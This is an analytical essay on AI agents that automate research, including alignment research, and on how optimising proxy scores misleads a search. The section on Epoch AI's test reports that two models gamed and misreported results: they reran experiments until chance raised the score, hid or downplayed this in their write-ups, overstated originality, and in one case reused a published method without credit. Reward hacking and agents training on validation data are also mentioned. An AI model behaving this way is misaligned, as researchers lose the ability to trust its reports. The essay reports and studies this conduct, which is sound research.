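However, evolutionary selection and the long list of ideas both did worse than agents that could interpret a failed experiment and decide what to try next. This suggests that trying many ideas and keeping the best was not enough. The more successful agents also ran tests that needed few resources before those that needed more. These skills are part of experimental taste, so the agents had some taste of their own as well as many attempts.

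A better test would give agents with better and worse judgement the same number of trials, or measure how many extra trials a weaker agent needs to catch up, but the study did neither. People also set up the project by choosing a problem with a single score, models small enough to train quickly, and a task that was fairly hard to cheat on. The number of trials depended on these choices, since agents working on full-sized models could have tried far fewer ideas for $18,000.

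### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 is a stronger test because it includes more runs and a broader comparison with people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request that the user has disguised).

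Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of all the results so far, then proposed a training method. It wrote a short paper explaining the method before it had any results, so it could not make up a justification afterwards. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the small model.

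The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured the method's gain as a share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 53%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

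The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an audit in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another through conversation.

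For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test it and try again. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method beat the best human idea by only 20%. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each problem. If the scores of human and machine ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. The average machine idea could therefore be that much worse than the average human one,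 and the agents' best idea would still be expected to match the best human one. This is only a rough guide, because the agents learned from earlier attempts and some of their lead is due to luck in scoring, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Trying many methods is also cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the processors, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour. When the score is reliable, there is little reason to pay a researcher to guess which of 150 methods will score highest.

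To test whether human direction would improve the search, Chen and colleagues then gave 30 teams of agents one human idea each as a starting point and let 30 other teams choose their own. The two groups did about equally well, but both had human ideas to draw on because every team read the same survey of human research. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%. This difference is only suggestive, because repeated runs varied by more than that.

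### More trials of the same idea

In the August study, the agents spent much of their work refining a single approach to a given failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the research literature. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one response over another. Across the ten failures, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

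In April, giving the agents different starting points had seemed to help a lot. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks. In seven teams, each of the five agents started with a different human idea. In another seven, the agents shared one idea, and the last seven teams were given none. The teams with varied ideas explored a wider range at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three kinds of team had settled on almost the same family of methods. Their final scores were similar, with the unguided teams slightly ahead.

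Several things could explain the different results. The August agents read the same survey and leaderboard, which drew them towards whatever was already working. The published methods for these well-studied failures may also have been good. The April comparison involved only one team of each kind. Neither study is enough to conclude that diversity always helps or that it never does.

Some evidence suggests that convergence left better methods undiscovered. In two more searches, Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated surprising. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap instead of 23%. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, but the new method did much better in the Petri audit. But the new sycophancy method did worse in its audit, so a filter for novelty is not a dependable substitute for judgement.

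Additional trials sometimes raised the score with little further benefit. Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard for two failures, deception and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material that a model is processing). On prompt injection, the middling method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. On deception, the winner did no better than the middling method. With only four methods for each failure, they could not tell whether further progress on the leaderboard had no effect or only a smaller one.

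The quality of the score also mattered. When one team worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team had not seen, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. A check that models still answered harmless requests kept the search from producing a model that refused far too much. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%.

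In an early trial on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was directly optimising the audit score.

The August study worked with well-known failures that already had benchmarks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. They warn that automating these tasks could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of whether an AI system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

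### Matching a recent discovery

Epoch AI's October 2026 test still used a numerical score but set a higher human standard. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

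OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new technique that beat a strong existing method. They had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its technique also made training much slower. Owen and Bye adjusted for this and lowered the figure to 15%. Most of what worked seems to have come from methods that Sol already had. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

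Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and transcripts show that both recognised this would be misleading. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both also overstated how original their methods were. A researcher who delegated this work would have had to check all of it, which would have used up much of the time saved.

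The agents needed more than a good idea to succeed. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered its details, yet neither fully matched its results. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. It takes some experimental taste to tell whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bug in the code, and Fable 5.1 seems to have judged wrongly.

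This was a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose SDPO, a human discovery, knowing it had succeeded. Most human teams with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good either. The agents fell short of one notable discovery, but that doesn't show they were worse than a typical researcher. They may also have had less room for easy gains than the agents in Anthropic's April study, because they started from a method that was already strong. The agents in Anthropic's study had to beat methods that recovered only 23% of the gap.

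### Two unpublished papers

In the Princeton-led study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers, with no number to optimise. Human researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it was built for.

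Kirgis and colleagues had an author of each original paper grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, a method they call shadow evaluation. They preferred it to anonymous peer review partly because conference decisions vary so much. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only those accepted.

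The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance of processor time. They handled all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

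Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders said the experiments were poorly justified, the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and the writing was very hard to understand.

Both graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on them too soon. They usually began with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on one after five hours, having seen a few encouraging results, and never tried the other two.

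The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed attempts to this general conclusion "a huge leap". The instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have encouraged this conclusion.

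The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback did not help much. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but they mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight. When a reviewer questioned the basis of the research, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

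They also had trouble using their time and money. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected it. They ignored some instructions too, including the page limit, and the conference would have rejected both papers without review for violating that limit.

Researchers disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or say the agents got locked into an early conclusion. These explanations suggest different remedies, and two papers are not enough to show which explanation is right.

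Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the original software had limited the agents. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake to the original agents, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving from one hypothesis to another.

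The study has several other weaknesses. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The human authors had worked for months and used far more processor time than the agents. The team acknowledges that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have contributed to Fable 5's poor result in Epoch AI's test.

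Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents began with attractive claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them. One possible reason is that repeating an experiment until the number improves can easily raise a benchmark score, but does much less to satisfy someone reading a whole paper.

A larger budget for each agent would probably not have rescued these projects, since two of the three agents left most of their money unspent. Someone could instead run a hundred agents on the same question and keep the best paper, which would be closer to how search works elsewhere, but that would require a reliable judge. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the human graders agreed with it about the final versions. But none of these papers was good, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

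## How does choosing research by a proxy lead it astray?

An automated search keeps whichever idea scores highest. The calculations so far assumed that the score equals the idea's true value, but few tests in experimental research are that exact. Repeated training runs give slightly different results, a benchmark contains only some of the problems that matter, and an AI reviewer may prefer a badly argued paper. Any of these errors can give the wrong idea the highest score.

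### How far to believe a winning score

Suppose, as before, that true values follow a standard normal distribution, but that the test now adds a random error. The error is independent of the value and follows the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

score = true value + error

This test is unbiased, since it is as likely to overrate an idea as to underrate it. Even so, an idea that scores 2 is probably worth less than 2. Value and error vary equally, so on average half of a high score comes from the idea's value and half from luck, which makes 1 the best estimate of the idea's value.

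Suppose each idea's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. If a machine tests ten ideas, the top score is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.18, and the winning idea's expected value is half that, 1.09. If it tests 1,000, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its expected value is 2.29. The larger search finds a better idea on average, but the expected gap between the winner's score and its value also grows, from 1.09 to 2.29.

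The error also makes each test less useful. With an exact test, the best of 1,000 ideas would be worth 3.24. With the noisy test, a machine has to try 1,000 ideas to do as well as it would by testing about 55 exactly.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and errors of one standard deviation, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the figure falls to 0.54, because the best option then wins more often, and can do so without a large overestimate. Both figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, as the original paper gave the second as 0.22.

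Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders earned some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

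The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse need not lead to bad decisions. In the example above, the idea with the highest score is still the best bet, and the only mistake would be to expect 4.58 from it. But this is true only if the errors are the same size for every idea.

### How the noisier direction wins

Suppose the arithmetic researcher is comparing two directions, each with 100 ideas and the same spread of true value. In the first, every test requires retraining the model, and the results depend heavily on the random seed, so the error has a standard deviation of 2. In the second, she connects a finished model to different calculators, and the error has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

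If the error has a standard deviation of e, the best estimate of an idea's value is its score divided by 1 + e². The highest score among 100 ideas averages 2.51 × √(1 + e²).

| | Retraining | Calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Winner's expected score | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Share of the score to believe | 20% | 80% |
| Winner's expected value | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The directions were equally promising at the start, but a search that keeps the top score will choose retraining more than 99% of the time because retraining's tests were worse. It will end up with about half the value it could have had. Most automated searches also build on their winners, so this one would then generate more ideas about retraining.

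If the researcher knows how noisy each score is, she can correct for the noise by shrinking the score, which means multiplying it by the fraction she should believe. Smith and Winkler recommend an adjustment of this kind. According to *Decision System Engineering*, a fixed pass mark for raw scores lets in too many candidates from the noisier group, but shrinking the noisy estimates reverses the bias. If a search runs each test once and records one number, the researcher can't tell from that number how much to shrink it.

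Eric Neyman works through a larger case in *How much do you believe your results*. A government runs 2,000 trials of health treatments, half with an error of 1 and half with an error of 3. In the noisier half, a careful official should expect a treatment's true effect to be only 10% of the measured one. Even if the noisier treatments were better by a standard deviation on average, the treatment that looked best after this correction would probably still come from the other half. Likewise, in the arithmetic project, adding 1 to the value of every retraining idea would make the winner among them worth 2.1, still slightly less than the best calculator. A researcher who corrects for noise may therefore have good reason to avoid a promising direction simply because she cannot yet measure progress in it.

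*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a possible case of misranking. One program searched for reward formulas for training AI agents, using earlier scores to decide where to look next, while another picked formulas at random. The best formula from the guided search scored 0.707, and the best random one scored 0.610. When the experimenters retested three finalists from each program with new seeds, all three from the guided search scored lower and all three random ones scored higher. The best random formula now led by 0.632 to 0.596. The optimizer's curse would explain why the guided finalists fell but not why the random ones rose, so the new seeds may have suited the random formulas better.

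### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional form, which arises from random error, is the simplest.

The examples above show regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for error, as when an AI laboratory adopts the training method that did best in a single run. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right in a sense. The correction shrinks the scores, which gives a realistic estimate of the winner's value and a fair comparison between directions. But the winner is still worth only 2.29, whereas an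 exact test would have found one worth 3.24.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works well for ordinary cases but not for the extreme ones that a search looks for. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Something similar happens in drug research, where chemists use docking programs to estimate how well molecules will fit a protein, then make and test those with the best scores. As they went from screening millions of molecules to billions, the best scores kept improving. But according to *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, a larger library is also more likely to contain molecules that score well only because of a weakness in the program.

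Larger searches can still be useful. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, chemists compared a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger screen led to more potent molecules, and molecules with better docking scores were more likely to work in the laboratory. The chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the score evidently remained informative in a range where one might have expected it to fail. It is hard to know in advance where a proxy will stop being informative, because the evidence for trusting it comes mostly from ordinary cases.

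Causal Goodhart happens when people try to improve quality by increasing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Careful researchers tend to run many control experiments and write good papers, so an editor choosing among papers written by people could do reasonably well by picking those with the most controls. If she then told an AI agent to add 50 controls to every paper, the number of controls would go up, but the papers might be no better. The Princeton-led team's agents ran hundreds of checks, which did not make their papers good.

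*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar risk with models trained to predict how people will rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so such a model may learn to reward length. A search for the answers it rates highest will then find longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the proxy for their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, but warned that later models might. The AARs' reward hacking is close to what they warned about.

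These forms often occur together but call for different responses. Rerunning an experiment with new seeds reduces regressional error, but it doesn't correct for something a docking program fails to model, or for an agent that has worked out the hidden labels.

### When a larger search finds nothing but errors

A larger search always finds a better idea on average if the test's errors are normally distributed, but not if the test occasionally makes enormous errors.

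*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, notes that bugs in an agent's code can falsely inflate its scores. Suppose a test measures each idea's value exactly, except that one time in 1,000 a bug adds a large amount to the score. Suppose also that these amounts vary so widely that the largest in any batch outweighs everything else. If no bugs occur in a batch, the search picks the best idea. If any occur, it picks the idea whose score was inflated most. That idea is worth 0 on average, the same as one picked at random.

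| Ideas tested | Winner's value with normal error | Winner's value with rare, huge bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The test with bugs works better in a small search, so a researcher who tried both tests on 100 ideas would probably prefer it and have little reason to worry before scaling up. But the value of its top-scoring idea peaks when the search covers somewhere between 100 and 200 ideas, then falls while the top score keeps rising.

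Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. The bell curve is light-tailed. Only about one in 110 of the values at least four standard deviations above its average are also at least five above. If errors follow a bell curve, a very high score therefore most likely combines a good idea with some luck, since a huge amount of either would be much rarer. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score can be more likely to come from a single huge error.

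For a true value V and an error X, they show that under certain conditions

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As the pass mark t rises, the average value of the ideas that pass falls back to the average of all ideas. This result assumes that value and error are independent, that the average value is finite, and that extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. It also assumes that the error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed and means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential, and there is no upper limit on how good an idea can be, the average value of the ideas that pass grows without limit.

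The effect of hard selection depends largely on whether value or error has the heavier tail. If, as many people believe, a few discoveries are worth more than all the rest combined, then value is heavy-tailed too. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that Kwa and colleagues later developed into the paper, points out that the theorem also works in reverse, so hard selection removes the error if extreme values are sufficiently more common than extreme errors. A search for rare breakthroughs could therefore tolerate large errors, provided that spurious breakthroughs are much rarer than real ones.

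Several readers of the post objected that value and error are unlikely to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues agree that this is a strong assumption. They give an example in which dropping it removes most of the gain, even though the errors are light-tailed. Values follow the standard bell curve. The test is exact for ideas more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the ordinary ideas in between, its error has a variance of 4. As the pass mark rises, nearly all the ideas that pass are ordinary ones with lucky scores. Their average value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because selection still favours the best of the ordinary ideas, but either way the search never finds the exceptional ones. A test with the same error variance of 4 for every idea would have worked better.

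Another reader objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is no worse than not searching at all. That criticism seems fair for the theorem, since a search with independent errors cannot do worse than chance, though it can if the errors depend on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They find that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

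There is little direct evidence about how heavy-tailed the errors in research proxies are. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text by how much people would like it. They found that the scores looked light-tailed and concluded that the errors probably were too. But they could not search all possible texts, and sampling can easily miss extreme errors because they are rare.

### Using one test too many times

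A search can also go astray when it reuses the same test. If the researcher checks every idea on the same 16 arithmetic problems, some methods will happen to suit those problems. She keeps the luckiest method, makes small changes to it, and keeps whichever change does best on the same problems, so some of the luck carries over into the next round.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much the score used for selection overstated accuracy in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that were not used for selection. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than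 on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A search like this can show steady progress without any real improvement. In one experiment, Hu and Tang started from instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, the loops' reported gains were 12.5 points at classifying questions and 14.1 points at classifying bank customers' requests. But on the held-out questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

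However, an inflated score does not always mean a worse choice. When the models started from simple instructions, a larger set of questions led to much better final instructions for the task of classifying questions, but made no clear difference for school mathematics problems.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found much less of a problem in more typical AI research. Claude agents developed models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, and checked their progress on the same validation data for up to several hundred rounds. Their results on validation data and held-out data stayed close throughout.

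Bertran and colleagues think good strategies in machine learning are simple. To test this, they had a model summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent beat the original result or came within 5% of it. A summary that short has little room for the quirks of a particular dataset, so most of the original improvement must have been real.

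Test size probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. If a model gets 80% of questions right in the long run, chance typically moves its score by about ten points on a 16-question test, but by only about half a point on a 5,000-question test. Every validation set in the second study had at least 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues cite similar evidence from human research on large benchmarks. Researchers built new versions of two image recognition tests that the field had used for years. Models scored lower on the new versions, but most of the improvements on the old tests carried over.

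When Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

Choosing by validation score can hurt results even when agents do not cheat. *AIRA_2* cites an experiment with agents in machine learning competitions. If they had chosen their final entries by the hidden test score instead of the validation score, the share that won medals would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the loss, because choosing by test score would also favour entries that scored well on the test by luck.

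Keeping some data separate does not always prevent inflated results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) studied evaluations in which a statistical model, fitted to past data, predicts how well a new policy would have worked. These evaluations could report gains of around 60% when the true effect was zero, even if the analysts had split their data into separate samples. A search that scores ideas by a model's predictions to avoid running real experiments may face the same risk.

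### Questions without a score

All these errors affect ideas that have a score. A search may also neglect valuable questions because nobody has found a way to score them.

A pharmacist who relies on the arithmetic model's doses needs it to get sums right, and the researcher can measure how often it does. The pharmacist also needs the model to flag prescriptions that make no sense. Suppose no benchmark tests for that. A search that optimises the researcher's score could try 10,000 ideas without trying one that helps with strange prescriptions. If it did try one, the score would not improve and the search would drop the idea. This would happen even if the score measured accuracy on sums perfectly.

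In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simple model of such neglect. People value several things that all draw on the same limited resources, but an optimiser's objective includes only some of them. According to a reader's summary under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the optimiser eventually sacrifices everything its objective leaves out. The reader objects that the model assumes every gain requires a loss elsewhere, which is often untrue. For example, better arithmetic might well help an AI model detect an absurd dose. But a laboratory's computing time and researchers' attention are limited, so working on one question leaves less of both for others.

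Neglecting a question that has no score does more harm as a search gets larger, because each extra test on the scored question adds less. With an error of one standard deviation, going from 100 tests to 1,000 adds 0.52 to the winner's expected value. Suppose the unscored question matters just as much, and a researcher picks the most promising of ten ideas for it. If her guesses correlate with true value at 0.5, her choice has an expected value of 0.77. By this measure, one untested guess about the neglected question is worth more than another 900 tests on the scored one. A manager who looked only at the scores would miss this, because the guess has no score to compare.

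### Is taste a better proxy?

Human taste is also a proxy, as a defender of automated search could point out. A researcher who likes an idea has not measured its true value, and she may prefer ideas that resemble her past successes or that would be pleasant to work on. What matters, then, is how her errors compare with those of the available metric.

If only the size of the error matters, a person's judgement is often worse than a test. A judge whose guesses correlate with true value at 0.5 is as informative as a test whose error has a standard deviation of 1.73. She is less informative than the test in the first example, whose error was 1, and slightly more informative than the retraining test, whose error was 2. A researcher with ordinary taste can therefore do better than a very noisy experiment but not a fairly good one. On questions that have no metric, even her weak guesses are better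 than nothing.

She can still be useful alongside a better test if her errors are unrelated to the test's. Suppose she rated all 1,000 ideas in the first example, and someone combined her ratings with the scores in the best proportions. The winner's expected value would rise from 2.29 to 2.45.

Errors also partly cancel when several people judge independently. The average opinion of three such judges would be as informative as the test with an error of 1, and the average of twelve would match the calculator test. But researchers read the same papers and often trained under the same people. If half the variance of their errors were shared, no number of judges would match even the test with an error of 1. Experts can therefore all be wrong about the same direction, as Wen and colleagues were about many of those in which their agents succeeded.

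This problem is worse with a widely used benchmark, because every laboratory that uses it shares its mistakes. Repeating an experiment averages out random variation between seeds, but it doesn't correct the benchmark's mistakes. If 100 researchers follow their own tastes instead, many will be wrong, but probably about different things.

People may also be better at recognising extreme errors. If every other idea scored between −3 and 3, a researcher who saw a score of 40 would first look for a bug, whereas a search that keeps the highest score would accept it. Neyman shows that the researcher's suspicion can be justified. In one version of his example, the official does not know how noisy each trial was, so a result of about 2.8 is the most convincing, and anything higher is more likely to come from an unreliable trial than from an excellent treatment.

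These advantages depend on how people use taste. A researcher usually judges a few dozen ideas from people who were not trying to exploit her weaknesses. If a machine wrote 10,000 proposals and kept the one she liked best, her approval would become the score, and the optimizer's curse would apply to it. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a more worrying example. A smart expert will ordinarily judge a plan for AI alignment well, but may not if the plan contains "superhumanly clever manipulation".

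## Do measures of success already distort what scientists study?

Scientists need jobs and grants, and the committees that award them often count papers and citations because they don't have time to read everything. Automated search would therefore replace a system that already relies on proxies. If those proxies do little harm, there is less reason to worry about a machine that optimises similar ones.

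### How carelessness can spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a computer model of what happens when publications decide careers. The model has 100 laboratories, all of them honest. They test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and a lab detects a true one with probability W, its power. Each lab also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for rigour. More effort makes a lab slower, because its chance of starting a study at each step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. But effort also lowers α, the chance that a false hypothesis will appear to be true:

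α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At the end of each step, the model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new lab. The new lab copies the founding lab's methods, with occasional small changes.

With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these results for labs at three levels of effort:

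| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| True findings per 100 steps | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| False findings per 100 steps | 2.8 | 13.8 | 60.0 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 69% | 88% |

All the simulated labs start at an effort of 75. A lab with an effort of 1 would publish almost nine times as much, mainly because it would get many more false positives. Labs that are slightly less careful than their rivals therefore tend to publish slightly more and start more successor labs. In the simulations, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose, although no lab chose to reduce its effort.

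Smaldino and McElreath then let labs try to replicate one another's findings, under conditions that strongly favoured replication. Journals published every attempt, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained. Effort still fell, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. In a simplified version with frequent replication, careful labs could do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection and had the highest scores, so promoting only the top scorers would also promote lucky labs, as in the optimizer's curse.

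Each simulation lasted a million steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, so the model shows where this pressure leads but not how fast a real field would decline. It also assumes that careless labs detect true effects as often as careful ones, which is why the careless labs make more true discoveries in the table. In practice, carelessness would probably cause scientists to miss some true effects.

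The historical evidence is mixed. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite decades of complaints. That suggests careers did not depend much on rigour. But if selection were steadily making methods worse, one might expect power to have fallen, and it did not.

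### More papers and more citations

In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) looked for signs of Goodhart's law in data on more than 120 million papers. Researchers who started publishing in 1950 averaged 1.55 papers in their first ten years, while those who started in 2000 averaged 4.05. Between 1950 and 2014, the average paper shrank from 14.4 pages to 8.4, and the share of papers that cited their authors' own earlier work rose from 3.67% to 8.29%. Fire and Guestrin conclude that publication and citation counts have become targets and are no longer good measures.

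These trends have other possible explanations. Some experiments need larger teams, and larger teams put more names on each paper, which raises each author's paper count. A scientist who has written more papers also has more of her own work to cite. The share of papers that nobody had cited after five years fell, which we would not expect if scientists were mostly adding worthless papers.

Differences between fields matter more for the choice of topics. Among papers from 2009, the median paper on microRNA, a kind of molecule that regulates genes, had 47 citations after five years, while the median paper on the metal gallium had two. A university that hired by citations would favour some subjects regardless of the quality of the work. Fire and Guestrin warn that a biology department might choose a specialist in epigenetics over one in medical genetics for this reason, but they did not test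 whether departments do.

### Safe topics and risky ones

Smaldino and McElreath's model is about how labs work, not what they study. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) suggests that hiring and the founding of new labs may also select against projects that are likely to fail but would be very important if they succeeded. According to *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), risky work does not earn enough extra citations on average to justify the risk. That analysis left out projects that never led to a paper, so it probably overestimated the average reward.

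In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it.

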